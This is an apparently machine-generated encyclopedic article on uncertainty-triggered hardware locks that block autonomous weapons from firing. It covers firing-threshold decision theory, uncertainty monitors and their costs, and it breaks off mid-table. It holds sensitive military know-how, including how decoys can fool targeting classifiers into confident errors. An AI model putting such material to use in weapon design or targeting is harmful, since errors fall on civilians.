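# Uncertainty-Triggered Hardware Locks on Autonomous Weapons

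## What an uncertainty-triggered lock is

An uncertainty-triggered lock is a fail-safe that stops an autonomous weapon from firing when the estimated probability that its targeting software is wrong exceeds a set limit. It does so even if the software has already determined that the weapon should fire. The lock physically withholds the electrical energy or signal the weapon needs to fire, so no software output can override it.

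An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. This follows the US Department of Defense's wording, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most commonly cited definition but adds that none is universally accepted. Most of the argument is about which weapons count as autonomous. In a United Nations machine transcript from September 2026, the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons explains that the group's definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. The chair also distinguishes weapons used against a particular formation that the attackers have chosen from weapons that choose their own targets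 within a class, which count as autonomous.

On that reading, a weapon with a lock is still an autonomous weapon, because it chooses and attacks targets on its own whenever the lock does not engage.

### From detection to impact

Take a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its users have sent it over a road to look for tanks. The engagement then runs roughly like this:

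1. Detect. The sensors pick out an object from the background, say a warm shape on the road.
2. Classify. The targeting model, a neural network that has learned from labelled images, gives the shape a label and a score: tank, 0.97.
3. Track. The software follows the shape from one video frame to the next and predicts where it will be.
4. Decide. The software compares the label and score with its instructions and outputs that this object should be attacked now. That output is the fire decision.
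5. Arm. The fuze leaves its safe state, so that a firing signal can now set off the explosive.
6. Release. The munition begins its final dive. (With a gun this is the shot, with a missile the launch.)
7. Impact. The warhead detonates.

The lock uses information from the early steps, mostly from classification. The barrier has to sit at arming or release, because those are the only steps where the attack depends on energy or a signal that hardware can hold back. The order of those two steps varies, and many missiles arm only after launch. Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones in June 2025 in Operation Spiderweb. By Ukraine's own account, relayed in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, some of the drones lost their signal and flew on under software control, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets.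 On such a weapon, the barrier would have to sit between target detection and the fuze.

The last moment at which an attack can be aborted also depends on the type of weapon. A bullet or an unguided shell cannot be stopped once fired. A guided munition can in principle still steer away or keep its fuze safe until shortly before impact, which gives a lock more time and more images to use. Even then the abort is incomplete, because a disarmed drone flying at full speed still hits something.

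### Monitor, threshold, barrier

The lock has three parts. A monitor computes the uncertainty signal, a numerical estimate of how likely the targeting model is to be wrong about the current input. The threshold is the signal value above which the lock prevents the weapon from firing. The barrier is the relay, switch or mechanical block in the firing path.

Robotics researchers already use the monitor and the threshold, and *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) states the rule. A model turns an input x into probabilities over a list of labels and predicts the most probable one. Each input also receives an uncertainty score u(x), where larger means less certain. Given a threshold τ, the machine acts on its own if u(x) ≤ τ and defers otherwise. A robot can implement deferral in a line of code, but the lock enforces it with an open circuit.

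*Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) defines two measures of how such a rule performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the machine acts. Selective accuracy is the share of those inputs for which its prediction is correct. If the uncertainty signal is good, a stricter threshold should lower coverage and raise selective accuracy.

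In a hypothetical example, a weapon reaches 100 fire decisions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The lock stops 12 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, so coverage is 80 percent. Accuracy among the attacks that go ahead is 97.5 percent (78 of 80), up from 90 percent without the lock. However, the lock also prevents 12 correct and lawful engagements (false trips), and 2 wrong attacks still go through.

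Now suppose that the signal is unrelated to the model's errors and the lock again stops 20 decisions. On average, it will stop 18 right decisions and 2 wrong ones, leaving 72 right out of 80. That is 90 percent, the same as without the lock. The weapon makes fewer wrong attacks only because it makes fewer attacks. The lock's usefulness therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the monitor, even if the barrier itself never fails.

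### Veto or permission

A safeguard can work as a veto, where the weapon fires unless something stops it, or as a permission, where the weapon cannot fire unless something allows it. The two behave the same way as long as everything works.

Human supervision can also work as either a veto or a permission. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drones of the US company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, which is a veto. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, however, the operator must make the final call on each target, which is a permission. If jamming cuts the radio link, an operator with a veto can no longer stop the attack, whereas a drone that needs permission cannot attack.

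The same logic applies when the supervisor is a circuit on board. Under a veto, the weapon can still fire if the monitor crashes or loses power. Under a permission, the firing path stays disabled unless the monitor is sending a live signal that uncertainty is at or below the threshold, so a crash prevents firing. Only the permission form is fail-safe in the strict sense of stopping in a harmless state after a fault. However, any monitor fault then also prevents the weapon from engaging, which armed forces will not regard as harmless.

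Designers must also decide what happens after the lock trips. A lock that latches stays shut until a defined condition is met. If that condition is a person's approval, the weapon acts alone in clear cases and needs a human in doubtful ones. If the communications link is jammed, nobody can give approval, so the weapon stays locked in the doubtful cases.

### How doubt can override a confident decision

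A weapon's fire score can be high enough to permit firing at the same moment that its uncertainty signal triggers the lock, because the two are separate measurements.

The fire score only compares a label with the others on the model's list, so a high score is no evidence that the list contains the right label. Suppose the list contains tank, truck and car, and the object on the road is a combine harvester. The probabilities must add up to one, so the model has to divide all of the probability among three wrong labels. If the harvester's outline is much closer to a tank's than to a truck's or a car's, "tank" may well receive 0.97.

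The uncertainty signal can also come from a source other than the main network's score. Five separately trained networks might examine the same image, and the signal is high if they split between tank, truck and car. Or the monitor might measure how far the image lies from anything in the training data. In both designs, the uncertainty signal can be high even when the main network's score is 0.97, and the lock is wired to follow the uncertainty signal.

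Not every monitor is separate in this way. One of the scores in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* is the margin, usually the gap between the two highest probabilities. If the top label has a probability of 0.97, the runner-up has at most 0.03, so the margin is at least 0.94. A monitor based on the margin would almost never block a shot with a fire score of 0.97. It is in effect a stricter firing rule applied to the same evidence, and it would let the weapon fire on the harvester.

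### The four cases

Once a weapon's software has decided to fire, there are four possible outcomes, because the model can be right or wrong about the object and the uncertainty signal can be low or high.

| | Uncertainty signal low | Uncertainty signal high |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | The attack goes ahead on the intended target | False trip: the lock blocks a correct engagement |
| Model wrong | The attack goes ahead on the wrong target | The lock prevents a wrong attack |

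The lock is useful in the bottom right cell, but it can miss the confident errors in the bottom left. A confident error is a wrong identification to which the targeting model gives a high score. The lock catches it only if the uncertainty signal is also high. If the signal is low, the barrier opens as designed and the weapon hits the wrong target.

An enemy can try to produce that combination on purpose. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a paper on advance directives for autonomous weapons, describes a hypothetical ground vehicle whose sensor is 95 percent confident that it sees a truck, when it is actually seeing cardboard cut-outs of wheels made to fool it. The paper notes that such a figure measures conformity with the model's training objective, which may not match the real world. The more closely a decoy resembles the training images, the less likely a monitor is to raise its signal.

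In addition, "right" in the table refers only to identification. A correctly identified tank may have a crowd of civilians next to it, and the uncertainty signal as defined here would not register them.

### Kinds of doubt

Whether a wrong identification ends up in the left or the right column depends a good deal on why the model is wrong.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. Through smoke at long range, a military truck and a farm tractor may produce the same few grey pixels, and further training would not help the model distinguish them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If the training set held thousands of tanks but only four tracked ambulances, the model would have very little basis for labelling tracked ambulances, and more examples would help. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike anything in the training data, such as the harvester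 mentioned above with camouflage netting over it.

A monitor can be good at one of these and poor at another. The margin registers the smoke, because truck and tractor each score near 0.5, but it can miss the harvester altogether. Missing unfamiliar inputs matters because battlefields are full of them, and some are deliberate. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare among the ways an adversary can distort what an AI system observes.

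Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the objects it labels "tank" with a score of 0.9 are tanks. Calibration describes a set of cases rather than any single case, and a calibration result applies only to the conditions tested. A model that is well calibrated on a summer range may be badly overconfident in snow. A lock can work without calibration because a threshold requires only that the scores put cases in the right order, and *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* uses its uncertainty scores only for ranking. But whoever sets the threshold needs to know what rate of wrong attacks a given value allows, and that requires either calibration or a lot of test data from the right conditions.

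### Weapons in use in 2026

In most attacks a person still picks the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in the UNIAN report that all systems now on the battlefield keep a human in the loop to a considerable degree. Drones commonly use "target lock" (a guidance function, unrelated to the lock described here), in which the operator marks a target and the drone finishes the attack if jamming cuts the link. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* described the Bumblebee drone similarly in March 2026 and held that no weapon was yet fully autonomous, which was already debatable. Just Security notes that the Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the US definition, and that Russia's V2U munition reportedly selects and attacks targets by itself.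 In June 2026 a Ukrainian developer claimed that ten drones without a communications link had found and killed Russian soldiers, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Ukrainian investigators also believe that the Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July chose its own aim point. Much of this information comes from belligerents and manufacturers, and Anews rightly cautions that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in a given attack. Weapons that select targets alone are probably in use but remain a small minority. That may change soon, as President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as next year (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

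It is unknown whether any of these weapons has an uncertainty-triggered lock. Two searches of a research preprint archive returned seven papers but no description of a fielded weapon with one. This is weak evidence that no such weapon exists, because the searches did not cover news archives, patents or manufacturers' documents, and armed forces seldom publish their firing circuits.

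## Decision theory: how much doubt should stop a shot

Someone has to choose the threshold at which a lock engages. Decision theory offers a way to calculate it from how likely the weapon is to be wrong and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in determining the inputs.

### The reject option

The idea comes from machines that read print. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated worn type and electrical noise as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a penalty to every possible outcome in advance, and the machine makes the decision with the lowest expected penalty. One possible decision is to reject the character and give no reading.

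Highleyman (1962) described a simple case for a machine that reads characters, in which every misreading costs the same amount c, every rejection costs a smaller amount c₀, and a correct reading costs nothing. If the most probable label has probability P, reading the character costs (1 − P)c on average and rejecting it costs c₀. The machine should therefore reject the character whenever P is below 1 − c₀/c. For example, if a clerk must check each rejected character, and a misreading costs ten times as much as the clerk's time, the machine should reject every character for which P is below 0.9.

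Chow returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) and showed that the error rate can be calculated from the reject rates. If the most likely label for a character has a probability of 0.9, it is wrong one time in ten. Anyone who knows how many characters fall at each probability can therefore add up the expected errors without checking any of the readings. This would be useful for a weapon, whose users often cannot inspect what it hit, but it works only if the probabilities are accurate.

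Later researchers separated two reasons for rejecting an input. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls them ambiguity and novelty. As *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines them, they correspond roughly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity and can fail to reject the combine harvester, so a lock also needs a test for novelty. The limit for that test is harder to derive from costs, because a model's error rate on inputs unlike its training data is difficult to estimate.

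### The firing rule

A character-recognition system can send the characters it rejects to a clerk, but a weapon out of contact cannot refer an object to an operator. It holds fire whether it rejects the object as too uncertain or decides that it is not a target, so its only two actions are to fire or hold fire. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, B the benefit of hitting a lawful target, M the loss from letting one pass, and C the loss from a wrongful strike.

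| | Target lawful (probability p) | Target not lawful (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | +B | −C |
| Hold fire | −M | 0 |

On average, firing is worth pB − (1 − p)C and holding fire is worth −pM. Firing is better when

pB − (1 − p)C > −pM

which rearranges to p(B + M) > (1 − p)C, and so to

p > C / (B + M + C)

Suppose a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a lawful hit is good (C = 99, B + M = 1). The weapon should then fire only if p exceeds 0.99. For an interceptor defending a ship, letting a real missile through could kill much of the crew, so B + M might be 50. With C still at 99, the required probability falls to 99/149, or about 0.66.

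If the uncertainty signal is 1 − p, the lock's threshold is 1 minus this figure, so the first weapon should lock above 0.01 and the interceptor above 0.34. For example, a one-in-five chance of being wrong should stop the first weapon but not the interceptor.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general formula for two-way decisions and shows that the costs affect the decision through a single number, which here is the ratio of C to B + M. Elkan also warns against measuring different costs from different starting points, an easy mistake to make with the interceptor. Suppose the ship is worth 50. If the starting point is a safe ship, a successful interception gains nothing (B = 0) and a missed missile means a loss of 50 (M = 50). An analyst who also enters B = 50 for "saving the ship" counts the ship twice, which lowers the required probability from 0.66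 to 0.50.

If the targeting software already applied this rule with an accurate p, a lock using the same p and costs would never trip, because the software would have held fire in every case the lock was meant to stop. The lock is useful only if its monitor has a better, or at least different, estimate of p, or if the software does not follow the rule.

### The same weapon in three places

Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, describes a good test case in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). A hypothetical drone loiters over an area, looks for enemy armoured vehicles and dives into them. In tests it recognises 99 percent of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10 percent of school buses for armoured vehicles.

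If a drone flags 99 percent of armoured vehicles and 10 percent of buses, the probability p that a flagged object is armoured also depends on how many of each are around. With one bus per armoured vehicle, the drone flags 0.10 buses for every 0.99 armoured vehicles, so p is 0.99/1.09, or about 91 percent. With ten buses per armoured vehicle, it flags one bus for every 0.99 armoured vehicles, and p is about 50 percent. With a hundred, it flags ten buses for every 0.99 armoured vehicles, and p drops to 9 percent.

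A lock would help, but where the weapon is used would still matter. Suppose, generously, that the lock stops 80 percent of attacks on buses and only 10 percent of attacks on armoured vehicles.

| Buses per armoured vehicle | Share of attacks that hit armour, no lock | Share of attacks that hit armour, with lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 98% |
| 10 | 50% | 82% |
| 100 | 9% | 31% |

In the last row, the lock cuts the number of buses hit from ten to two for each armoured vehicle in the area, but most of the remaining attacks still hit buses. Reaching 0.99 without a lock would require at least ten armoured vehicles for every bus.

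The same thing happens to a threshold that developers set carefully on a test range. Suppose the range has equal numbers of armoured vehicles and buses, and the developers correctly find that objects with a score of 0.99 are armoured 99 times in 100. They set the lock to allow fire at 0.99 and above. If the same camera and network are used in a town with ten buses per armoured vehicle, an object with that score is armoured only about 91 times in 100. With a hundred buses per armoured vehicle, it is armoured about 50 times in 100, and the lock would have to require a score of about 0.9999 to keep the original standard.

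Elkan's formula for this correction is equivalent to multiplying the odds by the change in the ratio of targets to non-targets. It assumes that vehicles and buses look the same in both places. It also requires someone to know the new ratio, which in a war can change within hours, for instance when refugees take the same road as a column of tanks.

Machine-learning papers often give little help in deciding how much doubt should stop a shot. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) reviewed work at three major conferences and found that most of it measured performance at a fixed threshold or on a fixed number of top-ranked cases. They argue for judging forecasts across a range of thresholds and base rates, which is the kind of evaluation a buyer of locks would need.

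Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, calculated when an air-defence system should declare an aircraft hostile, based on the costs of error and the expected ratio of friends to enemies. The paper's example combines a radio query that friendly aircraft answer, an automatic recognition system, a human observer and a data network, all with invented performance figures. Suppose the aircraft does not answer the query and the other three sources indicate "hostile". By those figures, an enemy is 270 times as likely as a friend to produce that combination. If friends and enemies are equally common, the probability that the aircraft is hostile is 99.6 percent. It falls to 97 percent if nine in ten aircraft are friendly, and to 73 percent if 99 in 100 are.

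A weapon that requires a 0.99 probability that its target is an enemy would hold fire in a mostly friendly sky even when all four sources indicated an enemy. In an evenly divided sky, it would fire at only about 13 percent of enemies, because the sources would give weaker combined evidence about the rest. The calculation also assumes that the sources err independently. If they share a weakness, their agreement is weaker evidence than 270 to 1.

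Trumbull's own remedy is for people to limit where and when the drone flies, and each of his measures changes a term in the firing rule. Keeping the drone 500 feet away from schools at night removes most of the parked buses from its path, which raises p. Flying at night also lowers C, because buses are unlikely to be carrying children then. A smaller warhead lowers the harm to bystanders. Operators must know where the schools are, but these measures do not depend on the model detecting its own errors, which is a considerable advantage over a lock.

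### The value of waiting

The firing rule assumes the weapon must fire now or not at all. Often the weapon could look again first and still be able to fire afterward, whereas a shot is irreversible.

Economists have worked through this problem for land development. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, asked when to go ahead with a development that cannot be undone. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the argument using two periods. A planner who develops now is committed for both. A planner who preserves the land now learns the true benefits before the second period and can then choose the better option. The expected value of choosing after learning is never lower than that of choosing the option that looks better on average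 today. The difference is the option value of waiting, which does not depend on risk aversion.

The same argument applies to a loitering munition with C = 99, B = 1 and M = 0. The monitor estimates p at 0.995, which passes the firing rule. Firing now is worth 0.995 − 0.005 × 99 = 0.5. Suppose another pass over the road would show for certain what the object is. If the target is sure to stay, waiting is worth 0.995, almost twice as much. If the target has probability q of escaping in the meantime, waiting is worth 0.995(1 − q), which is better than firing if q is below about one half. The munition should therefore wait in many cases where the firing rule lets it fire.

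This holds only if the second look is informative since, as Fisher notes, postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision-maker learns nothing by waiting. Another image through the same smoke from the same angle adds little, while a view from the side may show that the "tank" has no gun. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that the original result concerns information that arrives with time, whatever the planner decides about development. A drone may instead have to descend to get a better view, and the risk of losing its battery or being shot down on the way reduces the value of waiting.

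The option value is a reason to use a lock that holds fire and keeps checking new images, rather than one that stays locked for the rest of the mission. However, repeated checks can raise the chance of a mistaken shot. Suppose the monitor wrongly clears a certain bus in 2 percent of images, and the weapon fires on the first image that it clears. Over 30 independent images, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. The real figure would be lower because successive video frames resemble each other, but the lock should still combine all of its images into one estimate rather than give the weapon a new chance to fire with every frame.

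Waiting can also be irreversible. The OECD points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that both sides of a choice may involve irreversible losses, and missile defence is an obvious case. Take the interceptor again, with B = 0, M = 50, C = 99 and p = 0.9. Firing now has an expected loss of 0.1 × 99 = 9.9. Suppose a second look would show whether the target is a missile, but has a probability q of coming too late to stop a real one. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 50 × q, or 45q. Waiting is better only if q is below 0.22, and in the last seconds of a missile's flight q is close to 1. A lock that always treats holding fire as harmless would therefore suit this weapon poorly.

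### Objections to the calculation

Nobody can measure a destroyed tank and a dead child in the same unit, although the letters B, M and C suggest otherwise. Ralston accepts that the costs in such a model are "subjective judgments on the part of command authorities". Other analysts avoid stating costs. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares Chow's approach with two alternatives for cases where the costs have different units. A designer can fix the highest acceptable average loss from errors and then maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and then minimise errors. The paper proves that all three approaches lead to the same form of rule, in which the system acts when the expected loss on the case at hand is below a cutoff and declines when it is above. Two military studies, Laine's *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition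 with a Reject Option* (2005) and the later *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion*, set rejection thresholds under a decision-maker's limits and without explicit costs. Laine found that performance was sensitive to the prior probabilities, so this method does not avoid the school-bus problem.

Choosing thresholds without stating costs still implies an exchange rate between wrongful strikes and lawful hits. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) works backwards from a given pair of thresholds to the costs they imply. In the firing rule, requiring a probability of 0.95 means treating one wrongful strike as being as bad as 19 lawful hits are good, whether or not anyone intended that. The objection is right that there is no correct rate to discover, but every weapon that fires under uncertainty has some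 rate built in, and it seems better to know what it is.

Another weakness of limiting the average is that easy cases can offset doubtful ones. Suppose at most 1 percent of attacks may be wrong. If 95 attacks each have a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong and 5 others each have a 15 percent chance, the average is about 0.85 percent, so all 100 may go ahead. Anyone who thinks each attack needs its own justification should set a limit for each shot.

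The cost version has the opposite defect, because a large enough benefit can justify an attack despite almost any doubt. If a commander decides that one tank could settle a battle, B + M might be set at 990 and C at 99. The required probability then falls to 0.09, so the weapon may attack something that is ten times as likely to be a bus as a tank. Most people would reject that, and the law of war has its own rule on doubt. A minimum for p that no benefit can lower would fix this, but it has to come from outside the calculation.

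Another objection is that the probabilities may be wrong even if the costs are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class. For weapons, estimation errors do the most harm where the firing threshold is highest. If C = 99, B + M = 1, and the model estimates a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.95, each shot does as much net harm as four lawful hits do good. For the interceptor, firing would still be justified with the same estimate and the same error.

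A threshold can work without exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rule that acts above 0.8, which makes the same decision whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Franc and colleagues show that a score that ranks inputs correctly by expected loss is enough to build the best rule, and Elkan recommends finding the cutoff by trial when a model ranks well but its probabilities are overconfident. But developers are unlikely to have the battlefield examples needed for such trials. Experiments are also needed to show whether real monitors rank their errors well enough.

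A person decides in advance how much doubt the lock should tolerate, perhaps years before the attack and without knowing where it will happen. One objection is that this only moves the human judgement to a point where it is less well informed. Ralston answers that existing rules of engagement already contain such judgements in an intuitive form, which makes them hard to examine, justify or teach, whereas a written threshold is open to challenge. This is a fair point, but Ralston also ties the costs to a specific time and place, so the threshold should change with the mission. Somebody near the front then needs the authority to change it, and that person will often be under pressure to make the weapon fire more.

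## Experiments: does measured uncertainty reveal wrong identifications?

A lock can stop wrong attacks selectively only if wrong identifications tend to have higher uncertainty than right ones. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 1 means that some threshold separates errors from correct answers perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong. AUROC can also measure how well a signal separates unknown objects from known ones, but a signal that is good at one of these tasks may be poor at the other.

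### How each signal works

The cheapest signals use only the targeting model's ordinary output. The last layer of the network produces a raw score z for each label, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the raw scores for tank, truck and car are 5, 1 and 0.5. The probabilities are then 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and the margin between the top two is 0.95. The entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is 0.15. With three labels, entropy runs from 0, when one label has all the probability, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely.

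Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a constant T before the softmax. Developers choose T using labelled images that the network did not train on, so that its stated confidence fits the results as well as possible. With T = 2, the scores above give "tank" a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.97. The order of the labels stays the same. With only two labels, the order of the images by confidence also stays the same, so a lock with an adjusted threshold would block the same images as before. Temperature scaling makes a threshold such as 0.99 more meaningful, but it does little to help a lock catch errors that it would miss using the original scores.

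Monte Carlo dropout measures how much a network's answer changes when parts of the network are switched off. Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network many times and treating the spread of the answers as uncertainty. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found little benefit beyond 20 to 30 runs. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), the method often understates epistemic uncertainty, the kind that matters for unfamiliar objects.

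A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design but different random starting weights, and their disagreement is the measure of uncertainty. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) cites an argument by Fort and colleagues that ensembles generally do better than dropout because their members resemble each other less.

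Dropout or an ensemble can be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty separately. *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), a study of wearable heart monitors, calculates it as the entropy of the average answer minus the average entropy of the individual answers. Suppose a model must choose between truck and tractor, and the average probability of a truck over many runs is 0.5. If every run gives 0.5, the image itself is ambiguous and the difference is 0. If half of the runs give 0.99 and the other half give 0.01, each run is nearly certain but the runs contradict each other, and the difference is 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69.

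An evidential network needs only one run. It outputs an amount of evidence for each label, and in the usual version with K labels, the uncertainty is K divided by the sum of K and the total evidence. With three labels and no evidence, the uncertainty is 1. With 97 units of evidence for "tank" and none for the others, it is 3/100, or 0.03. Such a network can in principle output little evidence for every label when the object is a combine harvester. Softmax probabilities cannot express this lack of evidence. The result depends in practice on a training penalty that discourages unjustified evidence. *Invascal* (2026) tested these networks on laser scans of road scenes and found that the penalty was the main influence on calibration and could make the network overly cautious. An overly cautious network on a weapon would cause more false trips of the lock.

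Conformal prediction turns scores into a list of plausible labels with a statistical guarantee. Developers might take 1,000 labelled images from outside the network's training data and look up the probability the network gave to each image's true label. If that probability was at least 0.2 for 95 percent of the images, the system lists every label with a probability of at least 0.2 for each new image. The list will then contain the true label about 95 percent of the time, if the new images come from the same source as the 1,000. A lock could permit fire only if the list contains "tank" and nothing else. But the harvester with a tank score of 0.97 would pass, and the guarantee does not cover kinds of object absent from the 1,000 images. The 95 percent is also an average across all images, so it can hold even if the system gets most tracked ambulances wrong.

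Distance-based novelty detectors compare the image with the training data. Just before its last layer, the network has reduced the image to several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. Developers can average the features for each training class, such as tanks or trucks, and use the distance from a new image's features to the nearest average as the signal. More elaborate versions also model how widely each class is spread around its average. The harvester should be far from every class if the features capture what makes it different. But the network learned those features to tell tanks from trucks and cars, and if they miss the difference, the harvester's features will be close to those of the tanks.

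### What the signals cost on board

Running time and memory depend mostly on how often the network has to process each image.

| Signal | Network runs per image | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy or margin | 1 | Labels with similar probabilities |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10 to 100 in the studies below | Answers that change when units are missing |
| Deep ensemble | 1 for each of 3 to 10 networks | Networks that disagree |
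| Evidential network | 1 | Little evidence for any label |
| Conformal prediction | 1 | More than one plausible label, or none |
| Distance | 1 | Features unlike those of the training images |

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the energy of single network runs on a microcontroller and used these figures to estimate the energy each full method would use. Dropout with K runs uses K times as much energy as the classifier alone, even when the system then rejects the input. A small separate network can instead screen each input first, using energy E, then reject a share r as unfamiliar and pass the rest to the classifier. If one run of the classifier uses energy C, the average per input is E + (1 − r)C. At the settings that gave the best test accuracy, dropout used about 53 millijoules per heart recording, ensembles 9 to 18, and the screening system 2 to 7. Screening also raised the share of recordings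 that the system correctly classified or correctly rejected by 15 to 19 percentage points over a classifier with no rejection. The researchers picked those settings after seeing the test results, which makes every method look better than it should. Processing a heart recording also takes far less computing than processing video.

The energy used for computation hardly matters on a munition, because the motor uses much more, but delay matters a great deal. Loukovitis, Arsenos and colleagues (2025) tested aircraft recognition in *Model-Agnostic Open-Set Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection for Reliable UAV Perception*, running their detector at about 24 frames per second on a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, thirty full runs per image would take about 1.2 seconds, during which a munition diving at 50 metres per second would travel about 60 metres. Their distance-based method slowed the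 detector only from 24.07 to 23.96 frames per second. They also claim more than 20 frames per second on small onboard computers such as Nvidia's Jetson, but the speeds they report come from the data-centre card.

The smallest devices may not have enough memory to run an ensemble. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) tested uncertainty monitors on microcontrollers, including one with tens of kilobytes of working memory, where several methods did not fit for a simple image task. The paper's own method runs the network once per step and compares the result with those from one, two and four steps earlier. Its uncertainty score rises if the label changes or the features shift suddenly. The method was typically 50 to 60 percent smaller and 30 to 45 percent faster than ensembles and similar methods. But a motionless decoy would produce very steady output, so consistency over time is poor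 evidence that the label is right.

*TCUQ* also uses a form of conformal prediction whose threshold moves with recent inputs, and it limits how often the system may abstain. This suits a sensor that has to keep working, but it would be dangerous on a weapon. If smoke made every image doubtful, the threshold would rise until the weapon could fire on most of the objects it detected. A lock needs a fixed threshold, even if the weapon then stops firing completely.

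### Confidence that outlasts accuracy

Much of the research on these signals responds to older results. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern networks were often badly overconfident and that temperature scaling greatly reduced this on familiar data. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that good calibration on familiar data did not carry over when the data changed. Lamaakal and colleagues describe a similar problem on small devices, where networks stay too confident under blur, noise, fog and frost, so confidence becomes a worse guide to errors just as errors become more common.

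Hein and colleagues (2019) proved that a very common type of neural network can assign a probability close to 1 to inputs far from its training data. Such a network computes a function made up of linear pieces. Far enough out in almost any direction, only one piece remains, so the gap between the highest raw score and the others keeps growing and the top softmax probability approaches 1. Camera pixels have a limited range, so no real image can be arbitrarily far away. The proof therefore doesn't establish how high the probability would be for an image of a harvester, but it does show that a high softmax probability is not evidence that an input resembles the training data.

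Later work has reduced but not removed these problems. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed that treating just the last layer's weights as uncertain prevents extreme confidence far from the training data. Another remedy is spectral normalisation, which limits how far a network can stretch or compress the differences between inputs. With it, the method of Loukovitis and colleagues separated known from unknown aircraft with an AUROC of 0.98, up from 0.93, but one of their simpler distance scores fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Smaller networks, which suit onboard computers, also tend to be somewhat less overconfident on degraded images.

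Calibration can be very good in a narrow task. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a system that predicts positions in camera images to help land an aircraft. The system's predicted uncertainty, typically about one pixel, closely matched its actual errors. But a model can be well calibrated and still be useless for triggering a lock. Suppose a weapon's model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every identification, and 90 percent of the identifications are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate the right identifications from the wrong ones.

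### A direct test of the threshold rule

Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle tested the act-or-defer rule in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, a preprint from May 2026. They trained models to recognise human activities from video or wearable sensors, which might help a robot assist someone. They did not test any weapon.

| Dataset | Activities | Test samples | Accuracy | Accuracy above which uncertainty ranked errors reliably | AUROC for new activities |
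|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGO4D | 7 | 1,875 | 63.5% | about 58% | 0.35 |
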